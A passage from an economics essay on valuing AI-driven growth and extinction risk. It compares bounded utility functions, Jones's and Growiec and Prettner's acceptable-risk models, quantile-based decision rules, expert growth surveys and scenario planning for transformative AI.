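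Valuing outcomes by utility instead of output also changes the ranking of the safety measures. Suppose the catastrophe kills everyone. Measure A, which lowers its chance by one percentage point under every model, was worth 0.230 when valued by output, and measure B, which lowers it by two points under the ordinary models only, was worth 0.036. With a gamma of 2, A is worth 0.065 and B is worth 0.125, and with log utility they are worth 0.068 and 0.128. B is now better because most of the value that either measure protects comes from people being alive, which is worth nearly as much in an ordinary economy as in an explosive one. For the same reason, A is now worth its cost of 0.05 even if the analyst drops the explosive model.

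### When growth is worth a risk of extinction

So far the catastrophe has been separate from the growth. Jones considers AI that brings both, and asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth.

In the first of its two models, society chooses how many years, T, to use an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount for ever. Expected utility is

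e^(−δ·T) · (N/ρ) · u(c0·e^(g·T))

The first factor is the probability of survival, N is population, ρ is the discount rate and c0 is consumption today. Using the AI for one more year gains a share g of consumption and risks, with probability δ, everything that makes life worth living. It is worth continuing as long as

δ·v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c)

Here u′(c) is marginal utility, so v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. N and ρ cancel because they scale the gains and losses equally.

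Today v is 6, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. With log utility, v is 6 + ln c, which rises slowly. With a gamma of 2, v is 7c − 1, which rises almost in proportion to consumption. Society should stop using the AI when v reaches g/δ, the growth rate divided by the extinction risk. Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, so society should stop when v reaches 10.

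| Gamma | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. That is below v, which is already 6, so society should not use the AI at all, whichever gamma is right. Jones says both risk figures are made up, and the log result is very sensitive to them. Lowering the risk to 0.5% a year would raise the total risk society accepts under log utility to 50%, because society would go on using the AI for 140 years. With a gamma of 2, the total would rise only from 4% to 5%.

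### The price of infinite consumption

The second model has a single, immediate risk of extinction. If humanity survives, either growth is permanently faster or consumption becomes infinite at once, a case Jones calls a singularity. The acceptable risk is the one at which expected welfare is the same with and without AI.

For a gamma above 1, the singularity result has a short derivation. Let R be the effective discount rate, which is the rate of time preference minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Living at the ceiling for ever is worth ū/R. Without AI, people start below the ceiling by 1/(γ − 1), and ordinary growth at a rate g0 shrinks this gap by (γ − 1)·g0 a year. The present value of the gap is therefore

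[1/(γ − 1)] · 1/(R + (γ − 1)·g0)

Closing this gap is all that infinite consumption can do. Dividing its value by ū/R, the value of everything at stake, gives the highest acceptable risk. Since (γ − 1)·ū equals 1 + (γ − 1)·v, where v is today's value of 6,

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)·v) · R/(R + (γ − 1)·g0)

The first factor is the share of the maximum utility that people do not yet have. The second is the share of that gap, in present value, that ordinary growth would not close. With a gamma of 2, ordinary growth of 2% and an R of 2%, the factors are 1/7 and 1/2, and the acceptable risk is their product, 7.1%.

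| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When gamma is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing. When gamma is 2 or 3, infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does.

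The last two columns assume that AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%. This lowers R from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the discounted length of a life from 50 years to 67. This increase would justify a 25% risk even if consumption never changed, because 75% of 67 years is about 50 years. As people get richer, they gain less from each extra dollar, but an extra year of life is worth at least as much to them as it is now, so the ceiling on utility does not limit the gain from longer lives.

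The same result holds for one selfish person with a time preference of 1% a year, so it does not depend on valuing future generations. If the effective discount rate is close to zero, the acceptable risk in Jones's model rises above 90%, but that figure depends on the number of future people, which is a separate way for value to grow without limit.

These figures compare using AI now with never using it. Jones acknowledges that delay may be better if it makes AI safer, and a small reduction in risk would be enough to justify a short delay. With a gamma of 2, infinite consumption and halved mortality, the acceptable extinction risk is 30.4%. Even if the actual risk were only 10%, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk to below 9.5%.

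### A ceiling on gains does not limit losses

With a gamma of 2, the best possible future adds 1 to today's utility and extinction subtracts 6. The explosive model's 3% weight therefore adds 0.03 to expected utility, and an extinction risk of 0.5% would cancel that gain. With log utility, the risk would have to be 3.3%. If value were linear in income, no probability of extinction could cancel the gain. An analyst who moves from output to bounded utility should therefore repeat the tests for tail dominance and include any model that predicts a catastrophe.

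Extinction may not be the worst outcome on this scale. With a gamma of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is negative when consumption is below one seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that and do not think they would be better off dead. In a collapse that cut consumption by 99%, utility would fall from 6 to −93, more than 16 times the loss from extinction. The dismal theorem arises from the same weakness, which the analyst has to correct separately, for example by setting a minimum utility for the survivors of a collapse.

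Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion than Jones by valuing life more highly. In their scenario, AI takes over decision-making and either wipes out humanity immediately or raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, they find that a planner acting for everyone should accept an extinction risk of up to 45% with log utility, 0.28% with a gamma of 1.5 and about 0.001% with a gamma of 2. With a gamma of 0.7, the planner should accept any risk short of certainty, because utility then grows at 9% a year, which is faster than the discount rate and makes total discounted utility infinite.

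The drop from 45% to 0.28% comes partly from setting utility to zero at subsistence consumption. The results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption if gamma is 1.5 and 47,000 years if gamma is 2. Replacing these values with Jones's value of six years in the same model raises the acceptable risk to 16% for a gamma of 1.5 and 8% for a gamma of 2.

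The value of life can therefore matter more than gamma. Analysts should work out what any utility function implies about the value of a year of life, and compare it with what people pay to avoid ordinary dangers. A function that values a year of life at 430 years of consumption fails this test, because nobody gives up that much for one more year.

### Spending on safety without an explosive model

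If a safety measure mainly protects people's lives, large spending on it might be justified without any forecast of explosive growth. Jones (2025) tests this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by valuing a life at $10 million, the conventional American figure, which includes no gains from AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, although Jones does not assume that this was the right amount.

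In the model, an extinction risk arrives once, after T years, and a selfish population decides how much to spend on reducing it until then. Spending x lowers the risk from δ0 to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ0 + φ·δ0·e^(−α·x)

where φ is the share of the risk that money can remove and α is how effective the money is. People should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would have done as consumption. When the amounts are small, the best share of GDP to spend each year is roughly

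s ≈ W − 1/(ξ·T)

W is the share of one year's GDP that people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, and ξ is the fraction of that risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate.

In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove half of it. Remaining life, after adjusting for age and discounting, is worth about 120 years of consumption, so W is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6. With ξ at one half, the second term is 0.2, and the formula gives spending of 40% of GDP. The approximation is inaccurate for spending this large. The exact answer is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

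| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for extinction risk. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their baseline values, spending is worthwhile only when the ten-year risk is above about 0.24%.

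The 8.1% is an average of the best amounts for populations that each know how large the risk is and how well spending works, and is not a recommended budget. A government that does not know these things has to choose one amount for all the possibilities, and the amount with the highest expected utility can differ from the average.

The same check applies to Growiec and Prettner's estimates of what people should pay to remove extinction risk. With log utility, 30% growth and a 10% risk of immediate extinction, they find that people should give up about 87% of their consumption every year, for ever. Valuing a year of life at six years of consumption lowers this to 80%. Replacing 30% growth with 1.75% lowers it to 48%, which is still very large. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend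 much more on preventing catastrophes.

The case for some spending therefore does not depend on an explosive model, provided that the extinction risk is not tiny and money can reduce it. The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Nobody has measured how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk, and the baseline budget would be more than $4 trillion a year in the United States alone. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. We can learn from spending at that scale whether another billion dollars would be useful, but not how much good a fourth trillion would do.

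### Is gamma above 1 at incomes nobody has had?

The evidence for a gamma above 1 comes from how people save and take risks at the incomes they have. American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, while the explosive model predicts a 706-fold rise from today's level, so any claim about utility at that level is an extrapolation.

The extrapolation has only a modest effect unless output might become infinite, or so large that even its logarithm is huge. Suppose gamma is 2 up to ten times today's consumption and 1 beyond that. Utility then has no ceiling, but the explosive model's share of the expected gain rises only from 6.5% to 8.5%. Once people are ten times as rich, an extra dollar is worth 1% of what it is worth today, so further doublings of consumption add little utility.

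Uncertainty about gamma is a bigger problem because it recreates the mixture problem inside the utility function. Suppose a planner gives 90% probability to a gamma of 2 and 10% to a gamma of 1.01, and averages the two utility functions. For a gamble on infinite consumption, the acceptable extinction risk is 7.1% if gamma is 2 and 93% if gamma is 1.01. The weighted average of these risks is 16%, but a planner who maximises average utility should accept a risk of 61%. This is because utility has a ceiling of 106 when gamma is 1.01 and only 7 when gamma is 2, so the less likely utility function dominates the average. If the planner gave any positive probability to a gamma of exactly 1, the expected utility of the gamble would be infinite.

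People's choices also imply different values of gamma. According to the economist Philip Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, people act as if gamma were high when they accept low returns to avoid risk, and much lower when they save for a future in which they expect to be richer. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that it is not obvious that a gamma estimated from saving also applies to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. An analyst should therefore report results for several values of gamma, including 1, rather than average over them without saying so.

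### New goods can raise the ceiling

Trammell gives a reason to doubt the ceiling even if gamma is well above 1, because new products may raise it. If horses were the only consumer good, economists would find that each extra horse adds less to utility, and they might conclude that utility has a ceiling. But that ceiling would apply only to horses, because a middle-class person today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else.

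In Trammell's model, people spread their consumption, C, evenly over a range of products, L. Total utility is L times the utility from each product:

u(C, L) = L·f(C/L)

where f is a CRRA function with a ceiling. Doubling the amount of every existing product moves people closer to the ceiling, while doubling the range of products doubles the ceiling itself. The model could also explain why people save as if gamma were low, since they expect to have new things to buy.

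This matters a great deal in the three-model example. With a gamma of 2 and today's range of products set at 1, utility is L·(7 − L/C). If explosive growth doubled the range of products while the ordinary models left it unchanged, the explosive model's share of the expected gain would rise from 6.5% to 36%. If the range grew tenfold, the share would be 82%. Ordinary growth brings new products too, so these figures overstate the difference, but they show that the ceiling on utility depends on assuming a fixed list of goods.

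New products raise the ceiling on utility only if no amount of the old ones can replace them. Trammell notes that a loaf of bread twice the usual size does not meet this condition, but a first effective treatment for a disease might. The analyst therefore needs to ask what the explosive model's extra output would consist of, which cannot be inferred from the growth rate alone.

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) shows that measured growth can even fall when people become better off. In one example, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose quantity grows by 1% a year. People soon have so much food that they spend most of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1%, although they have as much food as before and the music as well. Trammell concludes that AI could bring an explosion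 in prosperity without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse. A 3% probability of 30% growth is therefore not necessarily a 3% probability of a large rise in welfare.

### Whose consumption counts

Jones's figures are for an American with average consumption, and the acceptable risk differs for other people. With a gamma of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone with half the average, who should accept an extinction risk of up to 4% a year in return for 10% growth. For someone with twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption, and the maximum risk falls to 0.8%. Jones therefore expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble. But they gain only if the growth reaches them, while everyone shares the risk of extinction.

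The three-model example assumes that everyone gets richer at the same rate. If the economy still grew 706-fold but all the extra income went to 1% of the population, expected output would be unchanged. However, average utility with a gamma of 2 would rise by only 0.01 instead of 1, and the explosive model's share of the expected gain would fall from 6.5% to less than 0.1%. Even with log utility, the average gain would fall from 6.56 to 0.11. An analyst who values outcomes by utility therefore needs to forecast how income is shared as well as how large it is.

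Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to take the gamble, and that their careers suggest an exceptionally high tolerance for risk. They treat a gamma of 1 or less as partly a description of such people. Such a gamma may help predict what those leaders will do, but it isn't a reason for everyone else to accept the same risk.

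Jones's calculations treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse because it also prevents all future lives, which an average over everyone alive leaves out. Counting those lives would lower the acceptable risk in a gamble that only makes people richer. The total value at stake would also again have no obvious limit, because a limit on each person's utility does not limit the number of people.

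## Deciding by medians and other quantiles

An analyst who does not want an unlikely model to dominate the answer can use the median or another quantile instead of the mean. In the three-model example, median output after 25 years is 1.64 times today's, and it would be the same if explosive growth multiplied output by 7 billion instead of 706. Quantiles describe forecasts well, but people who use them to make choices, for example by picking the act with the highest median, have to accept some strange decisions.

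### Why quantiles stay finite

A quantile depends on how likely the outcomes above it are, but not on how large they are. In the earlier forecast with an uncertain blow-up date, mean output at year 50 was infinite, but median output was 16 times today's.

Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, points out that quantiles always exist and are finite, even for fat-tailed distributions that have no mean. This assumes that every outcome is finite, which is no longer true once a hyperbolic curve has passed its blow-up date. If a model with 3% weight has already blown up, every quantile up to 97% is finite and every higher one is infinite.

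Medians are also hard to manipulate. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gives the example of a planner who asks citizens how many highways they want. People have a reason to exaggerate if the planner builds the average of the answers, but they can do no better than tell the truth if the planner builds the median. Likewise, if one of 69 economists in a survey changed a growth forecast from 5% to 500%, the average forecast would rise by 7 percentage points and the median would not move.

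### What a survey of medians leaves out

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the US economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. They gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast economic growth overall and under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks.

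Economists gave rapid progress a probability of 14% on average. The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth for 2045–49.

| Group | Overall | Under rapid progress | 10% to 90% quantiles under rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

The 14% is therefore the probability of very capable AI, not a weight for an explosive model. Even with such AI, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5%. Economists often mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of power and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter summary of the survey, some also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so.

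The final sample includes only 121 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, so it may not represent the profession well. Respondents also saw charts of past growth as they answered, which Karger and colleagues think may have pulled their forecasts towards the historical average.

AI has also advanced quickly since the survey. In the survey's slow scenario for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. By late 2026, AI models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The same economists would probably now give rapid progress a probability above 14%, but their growth forecasts might hardly change. A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the main survey. The panel's median growth forecast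 under rapid progress was 4.0%, only half a percentage point higher than the main survey's.

For their main results, Karger and colleagues combined the forecasts by taking the median of everyone's 10% quantiles, the median of everyone's 50% quantiles, and so on. To show how much people disagreed, they also fitted a bell curve to each person's three growth quantiles and mixed the curves into a single distribution.

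The choice of method matters if only a few forecasters expect explosive growth. Suppose nine forecasters are certain of 2% growth and a tenth is certain of 30%. The median of every quantile is 2%, so the tenth forecaster has no effect on the result. In the mixture, 30% growth has a probability of 10%. Karger and colleagues prefer the medians because they reduce the effect of individual errors, and because a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is not well calibrated. But someone checking for tail dominance needs the mixture.

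We can't calculate the mean even from the mixture, because the researchers capped growth at 10% a year to stop outliers from distorting the measured spread. We know how much probability lies above the cap, but not how far above it the forecasts go. For 2045–49, the economists' mixture gives a 0.9% probability of growth above 10%, rising to 5.0% under rapid progress. The AI experts' figure under rapid progress is 10.4%.

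Suppose an analyst uses the economists' 0.9% probability of growth above 10% a year in a 25-year forecast and assumes growth of 2.5% a year otherwise. Mean output after 25 years is 2.0 times today's if "above 10%" means 11%, and 8.2 times today's if it means 30%.

Removing the cap would not solve the problem, because each person gave only three quantiles. An economist who thinks 30% growth has a 1% probability can give the same three answers as one who thinks it is impossible. The tail of the fitted bell curve is therefore an assumption, and for a typical respondent it gives 30% growth almost no probability. To find the mean, researchers would have to ask directly how likely 30% growth is and how long it would last.

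### How a quantile depends on the weight

A quantile barely reflects the explosive model until that model's weight passes a threshold, and then the quantile jumps. The table shows the three-model example with weights of 3% and 6% on explosive growth. The extra three percentage points come from the other two models in proportion to their weights.

| Summary of output after 25 years | 3% weight | 6% weight |
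|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 90% quantile | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 95% quantile | 2.67 | 706 |
| 99% quantile | 706 | 706 |
| Mean | 23 | 44 |

Doubling the weight roughly doubles the mean but multiplies the 95% quantile by 265, because the weight passes 5%. Below 5%, the weight doesn't affect the 95% quantile, so two forecasters with weights of one in a million and 4% report the same figure. Few people can say whether their probability of explosive growth is 4% or 6%, so the 95% quantile can be less reliable than the mean.

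The jump would be more gradual if the explosive model had a range of outcomes, but the quantile would still rise steeply over a narrow range of weights. A forecaster can avoid misleading readers by publishing several quantiles along with the explosive model's weight and output.

### Quantile maximization as a theory of choice

Manski proposed that a rational person might choose the act with the highest utility at a fixed quantile. Rostek later identified the preference axioms that lead to this rule, known as quantile maximization. Someone who uses the 50% quantile maximizes median utility. Someone who uses the 0% quantile judges each act only by its worst possible outcome, and someone who uses the 100% quantile only by its best.

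The rule helps anyone unsure how to value extreme wealth, because it requires only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. With expected utility, the explosive model's share of the expected gain in the three-model example fell from 96% to 6.5% as gamma rose from 0 to 2. A quantile maximizer makes the same choice for every gamma, since more consumption is always better. According to de Castro and Galvao, in *Static and dynamic quantile preferences*, the chosen quantile completely determines a person's attitude to risk. A lower quantile makes them more cautious.

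Quantile maximizers keep several of the properties that economists expect of rational people. They can rank all acts consistently. Unless they use the 0% or 100% quantile, they also behave as if they had a single set of probabilities. They never prefer a stochastically dominated act to the act that dominates it. One act dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of utility and more likely to reach some level.

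However, they may be indifferent between such an act and a better one. Under Rostek's central axiom, each act has a pivotal event, and the outcomes of other events can change without affecting the choice, as long as those above the pivotal outcome stay above it and those below stay below. Rostek describes this as "pick a typical outcome and discard the tails". A median maximizer is therefore indifferent between a 30% chance of a prize and a 20% chance of the same prize, because the median outcome in both cases is no prize.

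Manski suggested breaking ties with a second quantile, then a third. A median maximizer could compare the 5% quantiles of two acts with equal medians and so prefer the one with less risk of disaster. But this only works when the medians are exactly equal. If the safer act costs one dollar more, its median is lower, and the median maximizer rejects it without looking at the second quantile.

Quantile maximizers also give up the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made one of the foundations of expected utility. Under this principle, if you would choose an act whichever model turned out to be right, you should choose it before you find out which one is. Suppose model 1 has a weight of 60% and model 2 a weight of 40%. Act A has a 51% chance of success under either model, and failure is worth nothing. Act B is certain to succeed.

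| | Median under model 1 | Median under model 2 | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Act B | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A median maximizer who knows which model is right chooses A in either case, but chooses B when they do not know. They would therefore plan to do B, then switch to A on learning which model was right. This happens because the median of a mixture is not an average of the separate medians. De Castro and Galvao (2019) note in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior* that quantiles lack linearity and do not obey the law of iterated expectations.

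De Castro and Galvao make choices consistent over time by applying the quantile one stage at a time, starting from the last stage. In the example, they would value A at 5 under model 1 and 2 under model 2, then take the median across the two models, which is 5. Since B's value is 4, the person chooses A both before and after learning which model is right. The drawback is that A's value of 5 no longer matches the median of its outcomes, which is 2.

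### Ignored risks can add up

A median maximizer attaches no value to reducing a risk of catastrophe that is already below 50%. Suppose the economy follows the three-model example unless a catastrophe, which has a 49% chance of happening, reduces output to zero. Median output is still 1.64. A safety measure that removed the risk but lowered output by 0.01 would reduce the median to 1.63, so the median maximizer would reject it. If the risk were 51%, median output would be zero, and a measure that lowered the risk by two points would raise the median to 1.64. The median maximizer would give up almost all of that output for this reduction.

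Rostek finds the same pattern in a model of American prescription drug insurance. If insurers offer full coverage at a fair price, every risk-averse expected utility maximizer buys it. Among quantile maximizers, only those who judge options by their worst possible outcome insure fully, and some buy no insurance.

Using a lower quantile helps only up to a point. Someone who maximizes the 5% quantile cares about a 6% risk but still ignores a 4% one. (Philosophers who defend ignoring small probabilities usually have far smaller ones in mind.)

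People who consider risks separately can ignore all of them and still face a likely disaster. If there are ten independent risks of catastrophe, each with a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%

A median maximizer who considers each risk separately will do nothing about any of them. One who considers all ten together will make a different mistake. Removing one risk lowers the total risk to 61%, and removing three lowers it to 52%, so median output remains zero. Removing a fourth lowers the total risk to 47%, and median output jumps to 1.64. The first three measures seem worthless unless the maximizer also plans to take the fourth, and after that the remaining six seem worthless.

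The stage-by-stage method has this problem built in. If the ten risks come one per decade, the median outcome of each decade is survival, so the method values the whole century as if survival were certain.

Financial regulators and banks face a version of the same problem with value at risk, a loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small probability, such as 5%. Suppose two independent investments each have a 4% chance of losing $100. The 95% value at risk of each is zero, but together they have a 7.8% chance of losing at least $100, so their combined value at risk is $100. Rostek replies to critics of value at risk that banks typically use it to restrict their choice of investments, then pick the permitted investment with the highest mean. But Rostek accepts that maximizing a quantile is the wrong rule when the spread of outcomes matters.

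### Between the mean and the median

Trimmed means and conditional value at risk use more of the distribution than a single quantile does. A trimmed mean is the average after removing a fixed share of the probability from each end. Conditional value at risk is the average of the worst few percent of outcomes. For the two investments, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is $80 for each alone and about $103 for both together. Because $103 is less than the $160 sum, this measure, unlike value at risk, reflects the benefit of spreading money between them.

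The table compares the measures in the three-model example, first with a 4% risk of catastrophe and then after a safety measure halves that risk.

| Summary of output after 25 years | 4% risk | 2% risk | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.64 | 1.64 | What is a middling outcome? |
| 5% quantile | 1.64 | 1.64 | What level can we be 95% sure of reaching? |
| Mean after trimming 5% from each end | 1.86 | 1.86 | What is the average if we leave out the extremes? |
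| Average of the worst 5% | 0.33 | 0.98 | If things go badly, how badly on average? |
| Mean | 22.1 | 22.5 | What is the average over every possibility? |

Only the mean and the average of the worst 5% reflect the lower risk. The mean reflects it mainly because of the explosive model, which accounts for 92% of its value, while the average of the worst 5% does not depend on that model.

A trimmed mean changes more smoothly than a quantile as the explosive model's weight rises. In the example without a catastrophe, raising the weight from 3% to 6% raises the mean after trimming 5% from each end from 1.87 to 9.7, while the 95% quantile jumps from 2.67 to 706. But the trimmed mean depends heavily on how much the analyst trims. With a 3% weight, trimming 1% from each end gives a mean of 16, trimming 2% gives 9.2 and trimming 3% gives 1.9.

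Trimming makes sense when extreme numbers are probably mistakes. An analyst who collects 50 published estimates of next year's growth may reasonably discard the highest and lowest few, since some of them will contain errors. But a forecaster who gives an explosive model a 3% weight has already decided that it has a 3% chance of being right, so trimming it before choosing a safety measure amounts to changing that probability to zero.

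The average of the worst few percent of outcomes is more useful for decisions about safety, but it also has a threshold. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the worst 5% of outcomes are all catastrophes, so their average is zero. Lowering the risk to 6% leaves the average at zero, even though this cut is twice as large as one from 4% to 2%, which would raise the average. The analyst can avoid this by averaging a larger share, such as the worst 20%.

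The average of the worst 5% of outcomes is always finite when measured in output, because output cannot fall below zero. With CRRA utility and a gamma above 1, that average can be an infinite loss, as in the dismal theorem, which is a problem a quantile avoids.

For some decisions, choosing a quantile maximises expected value. Manski points out that a quantile is the best forecast when the loss from an error is proportional to its size but greater for errors in one direction. Suppose a power company loses 19 times as much from each unit of capacity it lacks as from each unit it does not need. It minimises its expected loss by building for the 95% quantile of demand, because 95% is 19 times 5%. If demand rises in line with output in the three-model example, a 3% weight on explosive growth means building for 2.67 times today's demand. A 6% weight means building for 706 times today's demand,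 provided losses stay proportional over that range. A company that could add capacity later would have no reason to commit to either figure now.

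## Deciding by scenarios without agreed probabilities

People who disagree about how likely explosive growth is can still agree on what to do about it. In scenario analysis, planners work out what each act would do under each model, and average across models only if the choice requires it. If one act is best under every model, the weights given to the models do not matter. Otherwise, planners need to know only whether the explosive model's weight is above or below each break-even weight, where the best act changes.

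In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) drew five published views of AI as separate paths for world GDP per person from 2025 to 2050, ranging from an intelligence explosion to human extinction. They think the paths differ so much largely because AI researchers expect AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, while most economists do not. Averaging the five paths would hide that disagreement.

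### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, used a single model to compare three futures for the US economy. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. (Jones is again Charles Jones.)

The model treats the economy as a large number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. AI can help a worker do a task or replace the worker. Each scenario sets the share of the economy's work that AI could affect (m), the share of that work for which people use it (d), and the productivity gain where they do (a, measured in logarithms). AI then raises overall productivity by roughly

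s·m·d·a

where s is labour's share of income, 60% at the start. In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by 8.3%, because firms also invest in more capital to do the automated work.

AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers. People who lose these jobs have to look for work elsewhere, and few can quickly become electricians or nurses.

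| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
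| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up cognitive workers' losses. In the modest scenario, there would be almost no losses to make up. Weighting the three scenarios equally gives average unemployment of 6.8%, and a support system designed for that rate would be too large in two scenarios and much too small in the third.

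Korinek and colleagues say their scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. The scenarios are meant to show what different assumptions imply within one model. Published forecasts are hard to compare because their methods differ so much. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Peter McCrory, one of the five economists, says the scenarios "are not predetermined". If policy affects which scenario happens, a government cannot treat the probabilities as fixed when choosing a policy.

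Outcomes within each scenario are also quite uncertain. In the extreme one, the average wage could be from 9% lower to 30% higher than without AI, depending on how readily investors supply more capital. If wages for cognitive work adjusted immediately, they would fall by 42%, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

Even in the extreme scenario, growth is only about half the rate defined here as explosive. The model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce a blow-up date. It also omits rapid progress in robotics and any catastrophe. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

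Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers, and how long replaced workers would take to find new jobs. They then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and growth of 5.3%. About 10% of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario.

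That 10% is a share of people, not a probability, and the answers depended on the wording. When judging by a list of eight tasks, the typical cognitive worker expected AI to be capable of 71% of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, they said 27%, which would put AI's capability below even the modest scenario.

### One decision at every weight

Suppose a government is deciding how far to prepare for explosive growth. With flexible preparation, it drafts emergency laws and designs a payment system it could expand later. With full preparation, it builds everything now. The figures below are invented and expressed as percentages of one year's GDP. If growth stays ordinary, there are no further losses.

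| Act | Cost now | Further loss if growth is explosive | Expected cost at a 3% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 1.2 |
| Flexible preparation | 0.3 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Full preparation | 3 | 5 | 3.15 |

Let w be the weight on the explosive model. Flexible preparation has the same expected loss as doing nothing when 0.3 + 15w = 40w, or w = 1.2%. It has the same expected loss as full preparation when 0.3 + 15w = 3 + 5w, or w = 27%. Flexible preparation is therefore best for weights between 1.2% and 27%. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters and AI experts gave median estimates of 2.5% and 25%. If they used these as weights, both groups would choose flexible preparation despite the tenfold difference in their estimates.

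Someone whose weight is just outside the range has little reason to object. At a weight of 0.9%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.36 and flexible preparation 0.44. Even someone certain that growth will stay ordinary would lose only 0.3 by accepting flexible preparation. People confident of an explosion would lose more. At a weight of 50%, flexible preparation has an expected cost of 7.8, compared with 5.5 for full preparation.

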